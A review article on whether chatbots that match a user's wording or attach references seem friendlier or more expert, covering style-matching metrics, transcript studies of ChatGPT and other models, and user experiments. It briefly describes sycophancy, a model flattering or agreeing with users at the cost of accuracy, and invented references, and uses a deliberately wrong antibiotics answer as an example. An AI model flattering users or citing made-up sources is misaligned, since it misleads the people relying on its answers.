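# Rapport and perceived expertise in chatbots: style matching, citations and users' trust

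## What rapport, perceived expertise and calibrated trust mean

Chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language. Most current ones run on large language models, which produce text from statistical patterns in a very large body of earlier text. A chatbot's answer may echo the user's vocabulary, sentence length and tone, which is called style matching, and it may include references, usually links to web pages. Either feature can make the chatbot seem more likeable or more competent without changing whether the answer is correct. Researchers in psychology, communication and computer science study when this happens, how large the effect is, and whether users believe the answers that deserve belief.

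Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "I've had a rotten cold for four days and I'm wiped out. Would antibiotics knock it on the head?" The correct answer is no, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. A chatbot could give the same wrong answer in three forms. The plain version is one neutral sentence, "Antibiotics shorten a cold by about two days." The matched version makes the same claim in the user's idiom: "Four days of a rotten cold would leave anyone wiped out. Antibiotics should knock it on the head about two days sooner." The referenced version adds two links to the plain sentence, one to a hospital's website and one to a medical journal. A user who acts on any of these takes a medicine that will not help and may cause side effects.

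### What users feel, believe and do

Rapport is a user's sense that a conversational partner understands them and that the two get on. The matched version might raise it, since it repeats the complaint in the user's own words. Perceived expertise is how competent the user judges the chatbot to be, not how often it is right. The two links seem more likely to make a difference here. Both effects are guesses about an average reader. Some people will find the matched version presumptuous, and anyone who opens the links may think less of the chatbot than if it had offered none. That depends on citation support, which is whether the cited page exists and backs the claim.

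Trust is what users say they believe about the chatbot, for instance by rating it six on a seven-point scale. Reliance is whether they act on its answers, in this case whether the person with the cold asks for antibiotics. The two don't always match. A user may call a chatbot untrustworthy but still follow its advice because the doctor's surgery is shut until Monday.

Overreliance means accepting wrong answers, as a user would by following any of the three versions of the antibiotics answer. Underreliance means rejecting right ones, as a user would if the chatbot had correctly advised against antibiotics and they sought a prescription anyway. An experiment needs both right and wrong answers to tell a harmful feature from a useful one. If matched wording makes people more likely to accept any answer, it will look harmful in a study with only wrong answers and helpful in a study with only right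 ones.

Calibration is the agreement between users' confidence in answers and the share of those answers that are right. Suppose a user asks a chatbot 100 health questions and it gets 70 right. If the user is 90 per cent confident on average, confidence exceeds accuracy by 20 points. A second user who is 70 per cent confident in every answer has no such gap, but that confidence doesn't help the user identify the 30 errors. Identifying them takes discrimination, the ability to place more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. A third user, who averages 85 per cent confidence in the right answers and 35 per cent in the wrong ones, also averages 70 per cent overall but is far better placed to avoid acting on wrong answers. Calibrated trust usually means confidence that rises and falls with accuracy, so it requires some calibration and some discrimination.

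Matched wording and references may differ in whether they indicate accuracy. If a chatbot matches its users' style as often when it is wrong as when it is right, the style carries no information about accuracy, and a user who responds to it can only become more or less confident in right and wrong answers alike. More confidence would be an improvement for someone who trusts the chatbot too little. If a chatbot finds supporting pages more often for true claims than for false ones, treating links as a good sign is a rough but sensible rule.

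### Style matching between people

The expectation that style matching builds rapport comes from research on human conversation. Howard Giles's communication accommodation theory describes how speakers adjust to one another. They may converge, moving towards the other person's accent, pace or vocabulary, or diverge, often to mark a social distance. Listeners may hear a borrowed accent as friendliness or as mockery, but they generally seem to like convergence. *Does It Matter What I Say?*, a paper on how people react to ostracism, cites a meta-analysis in which accommodation was consistently associated with positive evaluations of the communication.

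Much of the later measurement uses function words, such as articles, pronouns and prepositions, which carry grammar more than topic. English has only about 400 of them, as Gonzales, Hancock and Pennebaker (2010) point out in *Language Style Matching as a Predictor of Social Dynamics in Small Groups*, but they make up more than half of everyday speech, and people produce them with little conscious control. If one friend works in an office and another in a quarry, they will describe their days with different nouns but may still use pronouns at much the same rate. The language style matching (LSM) score measures how similar two speakers' rates of function words are, on a scale from 0 to 1. This kind of matching is subtler than that in the matched version of the antibiotics answer, where the obvious copying is in content words such as "rotten". Neither speakers nor trained observers notice function-word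 matching as it happens.

Niederhoffer and Pennebaker (2002) found this kind of matching between students in private chat rooms and between Richard Nixon and his aides on the Watergate tapes, both over whole conversations and from one turn to the next. The degree of matching was unrelated to how highly participants or outside judges rated the interaction. They concluded that matching goes with engagement rather than rapport, so it would occur in a quarrel as well as in a pleasant chat.

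Other studies did find a link with liking. Gonzales and colleagues had 324 students search almanacs for facts in small groups. Members of groups with higher LSM scores reported liking each other more, whether they had met in person or online. In *Language Style Matching Predicts Relationship Initiation and Stability*, Ireland, Slatcher and colleagues (2011) analysed 40 speed dates. A third of the pairs with above-median matching wanted to see each other again, compared with 9 per cent of the other pairs. They also studied 86 couples who exchanged instant messages. Three months later, 77 per cent of the closely matched couples were still together, compared with 54 per cent of the others. But the score was unrelated to how similar the speed daters felt to each other or how satisfied the couples were.

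These are correlations, as Ireland and colleagues acknowledge. Matching might produce liking, or people might match those they already like. *Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking* adds that the pair might have been similar before they spoke. Later research also casts doubt on the romantic findings. In *Associations between language style matching and relationship commitment and satisfaction*, Bierstetel, Farrell and colleagues (2020) expected commitment to explain why matched couples stay together. They pooled five studies with 383 couples and found no link between matching and commitment (a correlation of 0.05) and at most a very small one with satisfaction (0.10).

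Papers on chatbots tend to overstate the findings of this literature. Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau (2025), in *Language Style Matching in Large Language Models*, write that relationships become more stable when partners synchronise their language, a causal claim based on correlational data. Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, cite Niederhoffer and Pennebaker as evidence that matching goes with rapport, but Niederhoffer and Pennebaker failed to find that link. Matching between two people may also be a by-product of mutual attention, in which case a program that matches a user's style might not create the same bond.

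### Warmth, competence and machines

Rapport and perceived expertise correspond roughly to warmth and competence, two dimensions on which people judge each other. According to *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, 2007), people who meet a stranger first judge whether the stranger means well or ill (warmth), and then whether the stranger is able to act on that intention (competence). The matched version of the antibiotics answer is meant mainly to convey warmth, and the referenced version competence. The important question for trust is whether an impression on one dimension affects the other, so that users think a friendly chatbot also knows about medicine.

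Huo, Li and Lin (2026), in *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, randomly assigned participants in China to one of two videos in which an AI presenter gave the same advice about sleep under the same "AI-generated" label. They analysed 536 responses. One presenter was more humanlike in appearance, gesture and phrasing, and the videos also differed in length. The more humanlike package increased social presence, the sense that someone is there, but had no significant direct effect on trust in the advice. The study did find an indirect path, in which participants who felt more presence rated the presenter as more credible, and those who rated the presenter as more credible trusted the advice more. However, participants gave all these ratings at one sitting, so the order of the steps is an assumption. The final outcome was also a stated willingness to use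 the advice, not actual reliance on it.

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed a series of experiments and argued that people apply social rules to computers mindlessly, without believing that computers are people. Researchers call this the Computers Are Social Actors (CASA) paradigm. In a 1994 experiment, a desktop computer taught students some facts, tested them, and displayed praise for its own teaching. Students then rated the session more positively on the same computer than on an identical one in the next room, much as people give kinder answers when an interviewer asks about his own performance. Other results concern expertise more directly. Nass and Moon describe people who thought better of the content on a "specialist" television set than on a "generalist" one. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, describe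 an experiment in which listeners thought a computer knew more about relationships when it had a female voice and more about technical subjects when it had a male one.

The CASA paradigm is a source of hypotheses about chatbots, not settled fact. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the 1994 politeness experiment with 132 participants, where the original had ten in each condition. The two groups in the original scored 5.6 and 4.5 on an index of positive ratings, but in the repeat both scored 5.7. Heyselaar suspects that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new, but also allows that participants may have assumed the two computers shared data and so been polite to both. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the effect should hold for chatbots because they are still emerging, though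 this reason weakens as they become ordinary. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the original experiments mostly involved a single session with a fixed-rule computer, whereas a current chatbot can adapt to a user and retain information about them.

Text may also be poor at producing social effects. Lombard and Xu class language as a secondary cue, weaker than a face, gaze or human voice, because it does not always evoke a strong social response. Informal, warm language does better than formal, cold language, so the matched version still has some chance of working.

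References are usually thought to work differently, as credibility cues, which are features people use as shortcuts for judging whether to believe something. *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) describes how features of websites and other digital media could do this. A feature supplies a cue, the cue triggers a rule of thumb already in the user's memory, and the user applies the rule to judge quality. A long message can trigger the rule that length implies strength before anyone has read it, and the name of a medical association can trigger the rule that experts are reliable. This requires the user to notice the cue, recall the rule readily and think it relevant. On this account, the hospital link in the referenced version could make that version seem more credible even to users who never click it. People refine these rules through experience and can also apply them deliberately, so Sundar does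 not treat them as mere mistakes.

One feature can trigger rules of thumb with opposite effects. In an experiment Sundar describes, people rated the same news stories higher when they thought a computer, rather than editors, had chosen them, presumably because machines seem unbiased. A more humanlike interface should weaken that impression while strengthening the sense of being with someone. The matched version of the antibiotics answer might therefore seem warmer but somewhat less authoritative. Brandt and Wang add that users may expect a chatbot to have a consistent character, so one whose style shifts with every message may seem incoherent.

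### How chatbots come to match wording and attach references

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token; software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The text so far includes the user's message, so a slangy question makes slang more probable in the reply, and some style matching can arise without anyone designing it. Developers then use preference training to adjust the model towards answers that people or a trained judge prefer. In a common form, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers tune the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. These people can easily see that an answer is friendly or has links, but they need some medical knowledge to catch the error about antibiotics. If they tend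 to prefer the version that matches the user's style or the one with references, training strengthens those features along with whatever accuracy they reward. One possible result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate.

A chatbot can either recall references or retrieve them. Without a search tool or a document to draw on, a model can only recall them. It generates an author, a title and a year as it generates any other text, and the result may be a real paper, a garbled reference or a paper that doesn't exist. With web search, the software sends a query to a search engine and copies passages from the results into the model's input. The model then writes an answer with markers pointing to those passages, and the interface turns the markers into links. Retrieval can also change the answer's content, since a good passage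 may prevent an error. An experiment on the effect of links alone therefore has to keep the wording of the answer fixed. A retrieved link usually leads to a real page, but that does not guarantee citation support. In the antibiotics example, a recalled journal article might not exist, while a retrieved hospital page might be real but state that antibiotics do nothing for a cold.

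## Measurements of how closely language models copy a user's wording

If a slangy question makes slang more probable in the reply, language models should copy their users to some extent. Researchers estimate the amount of copying by counting words in transcripts. Some find that models copy users more than people copy each other, and others find that models copy less. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in the scores they use and the human figures they choose for comparison.

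### Two ways to score a match

For a single class of function words, such as articles, the language style matching (LSM) score is

LSM = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

where a and b are the two speakers' rates. If articles make up 4 per cent of a user's words and 8 per cent of a chatbot's, the difference is 4 and the sum is 12, so the score is 1 − 4/12, or 0.67. Researchers repeat this for eight or nine classes of function word and take the average. Because the formula divides by the sum, the same difference costs more in a rare class: rates of 1 and 5 per cent also differ by 4 points but score only 0.33. Short messages often produce extreme scores. "Still not working" has no article, so any reply that does have one scores 0 for articles.

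Swapping a and b leaves the LSM score unchanged, so it can't show who moved towards whom. The coordination score can, because it treats one speaker as the replier:

Coordination = P(reply has the feature | message had it) − P(reply has the feature)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose 35 per cent of a chatbot's replies contain a negation such as "not" or "never", rising to 60 per cent when the user's message contains one. The coordination score is then 0.60 − 0.35, or 0.25. A score of zero means the user's choice made no difference, and a negative score means the chatbot used negations less often than usual after the user used one. The score measures only whether a reply contains a negation, so one "not" in a 300-word reply counts as much as ten.

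### ChatGPT follows its users more than they follow it

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, calculated coordination scores for a sample of conversations from WildChat, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. The sample had up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages, each two to ten exchanges long and held with GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4. The function-word score averages coordination across nine classes of function words. The noun score averages it across the 100 most frequent nouns, limited where possible to nouns with a synonym, so that repeating one reflects a choice of word.

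For comparison, Blevins scored two sets of English conversations between people. DailyDialog contains everyday dialogues from websites for English learners, and the Ubuntu corpus contains online chats in which volunteers help others with their computers.

| Who replies to whom (English) | Function words | Negations alone | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to user | 0.068 | 0.213 | 0.442 |
| User to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.081 | 0.141 |
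| Person to person, DailyDialog | 0.036 | −0.005 | 0.132 |
| Person seeking help to helper, Ubuntu | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.104 |
| Helper to person seeking help, Ubuntu | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.103 |

On these figures, users follow ChatGPT about as much as people follow each other, while ChatGPT follows its users about twice as much in function words and three times as much in nouns. Its score of 0.068 for function words is still small. It means that a typical class of function word was about seven percentage points more likely than usual to appear in ChatGPT's reply if the user had just used it. For a typical noun, the increase was 44 points. Negations stand out among the function words, while for prepositions the model and its users hardly differed (0.022 and 0.018).

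ChatGPT scored higher than its users in all eight languages. Its function-word averages ranged from 0.048 in Portuguese to 0.135 in Italian, and its noun averages from 0.360 in Turkish to 0.590 in Chinese. Users' noun averages were between 0.107 and 0.144. The finding that ChatGPT scored higher than its users is more trustworthy than the ranking of languages. The Italian dictionary covers only five of the nine word classes, and one of them, quantifiers such as "some" and "many", accounts for much of the high average. The Turkish noun list includes the English words "the" and "and". Blevins had conversations between people only in English, so the claim that ChatGPT exceeds human levels rests on the English data alone.

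### Models in a human speaker's place

Casual conversations between people differ from requests to ChatGPT, such as fixing a spreadsheet, in many ways besides who replies. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025), an earlier study by the same researcher and two colleagues, avoided this problem by using the same dialogues for both. Models received the first five turns of a dialogue between two people and wrote one speaker's part from the sixth turn on. The study compared each generated reply with the person's actual reply at that point and with a random line from another dialogue. The dialogues came from DailyDialog, film scripts and radio interviews.

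The researchers tested eight models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, each in two versions, for sixteen in all. The pretrained version was trained only to continue text, and the instruction-tuned version was then trained further to answer requests, as chatbots do.

In the DailyDialog dataset, human replies had an average language style matching (LSM) score of 0.54 with the preceding message, compared with 0.50 for random lines. Pretrained models scored 0.57 or 0.58, and instruction-tuned models scored between 0.49 and 0.57. About 76 per cent of the words in a human reply did not appear in the preceding message, compared with 66 to 69 per cent for pretrained models and 70 to 76 per cent for instruction-tuned ones. Instruction tuning therefore reduced copying and brought the models closer to people.

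Proper nouns were an exception. In DailyDialog, instruction-tuned models repeated them between two and five times as often as people did, and they did so in the film scripts too. In the radio interviews, where people often repeat names, most models repeated fewer than people did.

Some of the high scores of pretrained models may not reflect copying. These models use few quantifiers, and most human messages in DailyDialog contain none. Two texts that both lack a class of word count as a perfect match for that class. Instruction-tuned models overuse conjunctions, adding an "and" or a "but" where a person would often leave it out, which lowers their scores whatever the other speaker wrote.

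Grammar can converge as well as vocabulary. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, had OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o talk to itself about what makes a good day. They gave the copies 17 different styles and kept 124 conversations. For each grammatical rule that one copy used in the second half of a conversation (for instance, building a noun phrase from an article and a noun), they checked whether the other copy had used it in the first half, then made the same check against an unrelated conversation. The odds of finding the rule were about 22 per cent higher in the same conversation than in the unrelated one. The same method gave a figure of about 26 per cent for 650 telephone conversations between people.

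Kandra and colleagues also followed one pair of styles through 506 conversations and found that the two copies' grammar grew steadily more alike, with the largest change near the start. Rather than adapting to each other, both copies may have lost their assigned styles and drifted back to GPT-4o's usual manner. The first experiment guards against this explanation by including a comparison with unrelated conversations, which would also have grown more alike if the copies had drifted back.

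### Why LSM scores in real chats look low

Durandard and colleagues got less favorable results for chatbots when they calculated LSM scores over whole English conversations in WildChat and in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chats with 25 different models. LMSYS averages ranged from 0.63 for a version of Llama to 0.72 for Claude 2, though only 59 conversations involved Claude 2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both averaged about 0.68 in WildChat. Larger models did not score higher than small ones. According to guidance for the standard word-counting software, conversations between people usually score between 0.83 and 0.94, and even texts that are not conversations usually score between 0.75 and 0.88.

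The choice of model can't explain the contrast with Blevins, who studied GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the same collection. But the two scores measure different things, and a chatbot that keeps its own habitual way of writing while still adjusting to each user could score low on LSM and high on the other measure. Suppose articles make up 3 per cent of one user's words and 5 per cent of another's. A chatbot that answers them at rates of 8 and 10 per cent has matched the two-point difference between them exactly, yet its LSM scores are only 0.55 and 0.67. A chatbot that uses articles at a rate of 4 per cent with both users hasn't adjusted to either, yet it scores 0.86 and 0.89.

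Some evidence suggests that real models resemble the first chatbot. Instruction-tuned models have a similar habit of using surplus conjunctions. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles* (2026), a conference paper on 148,484 conversations between people and AI in mainland China and Hong Kong, reports a similar split, with the two sides converging in meaning in about 77 per cent of conversations but diverging in wording in about 57 per cent. It also reports that the AI accommodated more than people did. However, none of these studies calculates LSM and coordination for the same replies, which would test the resemblance directly.

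A simpler explanation is that 0.83 to 0.94 is the wrong figure for conversations between people. Blevins and colleagues found average scores of only 0.53 or 0.54 between people in all three collections. They scored single turns, and short texts give lower and noisier scores than whole conversations. But many of the chats that Durandard and colleagues scored were also short, and fewer than half of their WildChat conversations had a third exchange. The subject matter also differs, since people rarely paste code or ask for essays when chatting with each other.

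Durandard and colleagues warn that absolute scores depend on context, and their own results show this. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 0.56 when it answered opening messages from WildChat and 0.79 when it continued excerpts from novels. That difference of 0.23 is larger than the 0.15 gap between the WildChat average and the bottom of the human range. When people and instruction-tuned models replied at the same points in the same dialogues, neither group scored consistently higher. The low scores in real chats are therefore not good evidence that chatbots match less than people do, although chatbots may well have a register of their own.

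### How much is topic and how much is length

The noun scores have a different weakness. A useful answer to someone who asks why their code gives an error can hardly avoid the words "code" and "error", both of which are on Blevins's English list. Limiting the list to nouns with synonyms helps only if the synonym would fit. In the example of the user with a cold, all three versions of the chatbot's answer repeat "antibiotics", but only one copies the user's manner. Much of the 0.442 could therefore come from staying on the subject. Negations may have the same problem, because a reply to "it doesn't start" may need to say what to do if it doesn't.

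Comparing a model with a person who answers the same message removes part of this objection, since both have the same topic. Eberstadt (2026) made this comparison in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, using the DailyDialog replies of the same sixteen models. All sixteen used vocabulary closer to the preceding message than the human replies did. The models may be copying, or they may stick to the topic where a person would change the subject.

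Eberstadt's main analysis concerned grammar and shows that length can reverse a result. Instruction-tuned models reused 19 to 26 per cent of the grammatical rules in the preceding message, compared with 14 to 17 per cent for their pretrained versions. Every instruction-tuned model also reused more than the human replies did. But the instruction-tuned models' replies contained more grammatical structure, and a reply with more rules will share more of them with any message. These replies also overlapped more with messages from unrelated conversations. Once Eberstadt held the amount of structure constant, the odds of reusing a rule were about 40 per cent lower for instruction-tuned models than for pretrained ones, and three of the eight instruction-tuned models were indistinguishable from people.

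Total overlap better describes what a user sees, because the user reads the whole reply, whatever its length. The adjusted figure better reflects the models' tendency to copy. Neither describes a typical chatbot answer very well, because the models could write at most 40 tokens per reply.

Length distorts coordination scores too. With a little algebra, the coordination score becomes a product:

Coordination = P(message lacks the feature) × [P(reply has it | message had it) − P(reply has it | message lacked it)]

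In the earlier example, replies contain a negation 60 per cent of the time after messages that contain one and 10 per cent of the time after messages that don't. If half of the user's messages contain a negation, the score is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If nine in ten do, the score falls to 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05, although the chatbot responds to the user just as strongly.

This matters because chatbots write much more than their users. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) studied 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o from WildChat, in which the median user message was 18 tokens long and the median reply 271. A message of 271 tokens will nearly always contain an article, a preposition and a pronoun, so a user who replies to it can only get a low score on those classes. Message length may therefore explain some of the difference between ChatGPT's score of 0.068 and its users' 0.035.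 Long replies also lower ChatGPT's own score, because they usually contain a preposition whatever the user wrote. Most messages lack any particular noun, so the first term of the product stays near 1 for nouns, but a long reply has more room to repeat the user's nouns than a short one.

Chen and colleagues instead measured how much more similar GPT-4o's function words were to those of its own user than to those of a random user from another conversation. The difference was 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1 (the match with Blevins's figure is a coincidence). The corresponding difference for users was 0.037. GPT-4o's general habits and the length of its answers can't easily explain the difference, because the reply is the same in both comparisons. Topic could, because the random user was usually talking about something else. For users, the difference was three times as large in conversations about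 code as in miscellaneous ones.

In this study, the matching was strongest in GPT-4o's first reply, where similarity to its own user exceeded similarity to a random user by 0.171. The gap then fell to about 0.068 and stayed there for the next ten replies. Durandard and colleagues likewise found a drop after the first exchange and no change later, and Blevins found no consistent trend over turns. Users, by contrast, moved slightly towards GPT-4o as conversations went on, but only in how often they used words such as "I" and "you".

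The more direct measurements suggest that a chatbot responds to a user's style at once and does not get steadily better at matching it within a conversation. *Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry* (Chang and Wang, 2025) reports instead that users and models converge as they talk, based on conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and several models. Its evidence is that the effect of conversation length was above average in 58 of 98 word categories. This does not establish convergence, because roughly half of any set of categories will be above their own average.

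### Measurements on newer models

Most of these results come from models from 2024 or earlier. The Gemma 3 models are from 2025 but are fairly small. GPT-5, also from 2025, was tested in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), which shows how misleading raw overlap can be. Pairs of GPT-5 agents played a game in which one describes an abstract shape and the other has to find it among 20 on a board. People who play this game soon invent short names for the shapes, such as "the batman", and by the end of a session their descriptions contain about a third as many content words as at the start. GPT-5's descriptions barely got shorter.

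In games where two GPT-5 agents described shapes, an average of 98 per cent of an agent's turns contained a word or phrase that its partner also used. Wang and colleagues found the same figure when they paired descriptions of the same shape from different games, whose agents had never interacted. For people, the odds of a shared word or phrase were nearly seven times as high with a real partner as with one from another game. GPT-5 averaged about 59 tokens per turn against 7 for people, and two long descriptions of one shape by the same model will share words even if neither copies the other.

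Both agents already wrote in the same way, so neither had much to adapt to, and the result does not mean that GPT-5 fails to match human users. The experiment shows that without this kind of comparison, researchers can mistake shared habits for adaptation.

Models can pick up each other's writing habits. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) compares how models write in long conversations with other models and with copies of themselves. Models paired with Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, adopted more of its bold type, its remarks about being an AI and its phrases for ending a conversation. Counts of function words do not capture formatting, and few users write in bold. These studies do not measure how GPT-5 or a later model responds to a person's style in ordinary use.

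### Why models match

The best-supported explanation for this copying is that language models continue the pattern of the text in front of them. Pretrained models, which have no further training as assistants, matched the preceding message more closely than people did on several measures. When Eberstadt held the amount of structure constant, the models' odds of reusing a grammatical rule were two to two and a half times those of human replies. Blevins and colleagues suggest that this comes from training on whole documents. Most documents have one author and a consistent style, so a model that learns to predict the next word also learns that the style will probably continue. Kandra and colleagues add that a model can draw on the exact wording of a long conversation, whereas a person remembers little more than the gist. Neither explanation requires a wish to be liked, which is the usual explanation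 for why people match each other's wording.

Preference training is harder to assess. If raters favour answers that sound like the user, models with this training should match the user's wording more than models without it. Comparisons between pretrained and instruction-tuned versions only partly fit this prediction. Matching of function words mostly fell after tuning, as did the reuse of vocabulary in general. But repetition of proper nouns rose in all three collections, and replies moved closer in meaning to the preceding message in all eight of Eberstadt's pairs. Tuned models seem to copy less of the user's style and keep more closely to the user's subject, which would also help explain ChatGPT's high noun scores.

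Instruction tuning usually combines several stages, including training on example answers and training on preferences. The published comparisons measure the combined effect of these stages, so preference training could have increased style matching while another stage reduced it by more. To find out, researchers would need to test the same model immediately before and after preference training.

Explicit instructions can also increase matching. Durandard and colleagues tested two instructions on Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose average LSM score across three kinds of text was 0.64. One explained how to calculate LSM and told the model to score as high as possible, and the other described an empathetic and supportive character. Both raised the average to about 0.67. A third method adjusted the probability of each next word so that each class of function words appeared at closer to its target rate,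 which raised the average to 0.71. Models can also match without such instructions. The sixteen models in the study by Blevins and colleagues were asked only to continue the conversation and had no memory of the speaker beyond the dialogue.

Developers of commercial chatbots can add hidden instructions about tone, users can set preferences, and some chatbots store facts from earlier conversations. Chen and colleagues point out that such settings may have strengthened the match in GPT-4o's first replies, but WildChat does not record them. In *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions linked to AI use, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) distinguish copying a user's words and grammar from what they call hyperpersonalised generation, which they connect with a shared understanding of meaning. Transcripts rarely allow that distinction, because a chatbot that uses a person's favourite expression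 may have copied it from the last message or retrieved it from a stored profile, and the reply looks the same either way.

### From wording to impressions

None of these scores measures users' opinions. Blevins and colleagues expect chatbots that match wording as people do to lead users to trust unreliable answers, but their models were finishing other people's dialogues, so there were no users whose trust could be measured. Matching on the scale found here may not have any effect. A difference of a few percentage points in function words may be too small to influence people who don't notice it. Repeated nouns are easier to see, but readers may take them as either a sign of attention or padding.

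Chen and colleagues found no relation between how closely a user's function words resembled GPT-4o's and how long the conversation lasted (a correlation of 0.01). One might expect similarity to lead to longer conversations if it made them more enjoyable, but people also keep talking to a chatbot because it keeps getting the answer wrong. The sample also excluded anyone who left before the fifth exchange.

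Experiments that vary an answer's style but keep its claim the same can test whether the user with the cold would find the matched answer friendlier or more expert than the plain one.

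## Experiments on chatbots that match the user's style

Style matching could increase rapport, make a chatbot seem more competent, or lead users to accept more of its answers. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a user with a cold who says they feel "wiped out" may like hearing the chatbot repeat the phrase and still ask a pharmacist about antibiotics. Most experiments on matching measured something close to rapport, and few measured perceived competence or whether users accepted the chatbot's answers.

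The experiments also differed in what the chatbot matched. Some chatbots copied words from the user's messages, while others adjusted their tone, imitated the user's personality or wrote in the dialect of a group the user belonged to. Copying words is closest to what researchers count in transcripts, but the larger experiments tested other kinds of matching.

### Early agents that copied words

Before large language models, developers had to write rules to make a chatbot match a user's style. *Talk to Me on My Level* (Spillner and Wenig, 2021) tested three versions of Konrad, a chatbot that answered questions about films at a fictional cinema. The first filled in fixed templates. The second replaced words in the templates with the user's own, so that someone who asked about the "story" got an answer that said "story" rather than "plot". The third rearranged the user's question into an answer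 and copied some of its punctuation and emoji. All three gave the same information. The 75 participants, 25 for each version, had to find a film they wanted to see.

On a 100-point scale, frustration averaged 55 with the fixed templates, 36 with the replaced words and 38 with the rearranged questions. Only the drop to 36 was statistically significant. Replacing words also cut the effort people reported, from 56 to 39. Matching apparently made the task easier, perhaps because people find an answer easier to follow when it uses their own terms. But participants found the three versions about equally friendly, polite, natural and knowledgeable about films. Konrad also failed on 23 per cent of queries, which may have influenced opinions of its knowledge more than its vocabulary did.

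Hoegen and colleagues (2019), in *An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent*, tested a voice assistant that adapted to how people spoke. The 30 participants as a whole rated it no more trustworthy than a version that did not adapt, and they rated the conversations no better. Only people with a "high-consideration" style, who tend to leave others more room to talk, trusted the matching assistant more, rating its trustworthiness 4.56 compared with 3.6 for the other version. Spillner and Wenig cite the study as showing that users trusted the assistant more when it matched their style, but this result comes from only part of a very small sample.

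*Towards Stable and Personalised Profiles for Lexical Alignment in Spoken Human-Agent Dialogue* (2025) also cites several studies that found word matching improved people's view of an agent. Student projects have been less encouraging. In *Exploring lexical alignment for understandable information from trusted healthcare chatbots*, 24 people, in two groups of 12, used a health chatbot that either adopted their preferred terms or didn't. Matching made the language seem easier but had no significant effect on trust or understanding, though a study this small could easily have missed a real effect. Participants based their trust mainly on the chatbot's sources. Zhao (2024), in *Exploring Lexical Alignment Influences in Price Bargain Chatbot*, tested a chatbot that matched users' words while haggling over a price. McMahon (2026) reports in *Why Are You Arguing With Me?* that the matching had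 no significant effect on satisfaction or perceived trustworthiness.

### A chatbot that adjusted its tone

Language models can change their tone without hand-written templates. Brandt and Wang had 162 American adults chat for ten minutes with Kagami, a companion chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. For half the participants, the model had a fixed instruction to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". For the rest, before each reply, software analysed the function words in the user's last five messages and turned the result into an instruction, for example to be casual, friendly and social.

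The researchers expected the adaptive version to do better, but participants found it less satisfying than the version with a fixed style (d = 0.35). The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Participants also found the adaptive version less personal and less humanlike. It averaged 3.74 out of 5 for seeming to adapt to the way they talked, compared with 4.14 for the fixed-style version (d = 0.48). The two versions did not differ significantly in rapport or trust.

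Brandt and Wang call this the adaptation paradox and suggest that a style that keeps shifting comes across as incoherent. Someone who makes a joke and then asks a serious question might get a breezy reply followed by a stiff one. The user notices the shift but not the reason for it, and takes it for inconsistency rather than attention. A chatbot with a steady manner can still respond closely to what the user says, which may be what people meant when they called it adaptive.

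This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The survey included a question about whether the chatbot's style was consistent, but the paper doesn't report the answers. The experiment also didn't compare a chatbot that matched users' style with one that didn't. The two versions had similar average LSM scores, although matching declined during conversations with the fixed version and held steadier with the adaptive one. The similar averages are less surprising given Blevins's finding that ChatGPT follows its users' wording without special instruction. Participants may simply have preferred a moderately formal tone to whatever tone the software selected.

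The harm from adapting is also less certain than the lack of benefit. Brandt and Wang tested seven outcomes, and the more outcomes researchers test, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction, a common way to account for this, would require a p value below 0.007, but the lowest, for satisfaction, was 0.009.

The experiment tested one algorithm in one short conversation, with about 80 people per style. A stable character probably matters more in a companion than in a program that fixes spreadsheets. The same participants also designed a picture for Kagami, chose a ready-made one or saw none. Those who designed a picture reported more rapport than those who chose one (3.96 against 3.53 out of 5), though neither group differed significantly from those who saw none. The rapport questions could therefore detect a difference of about 0.4 points, at least between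 groups of this size.

### Chatbots that mirrored personality

Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026), in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, got more favourable results by matching personality. They recruited 100 people for each of three experiments. Participants had a text conversation with each of two chatbots, knowing that both were AI, and then rated six statements, such as "I felt that they understood me" and "I would chat with them again". The average rating, from −2 to +2, measures affiliation, which is close to rapport. The researchers did not measure how competent the chatbots seemed or whether participants accepted their answers.

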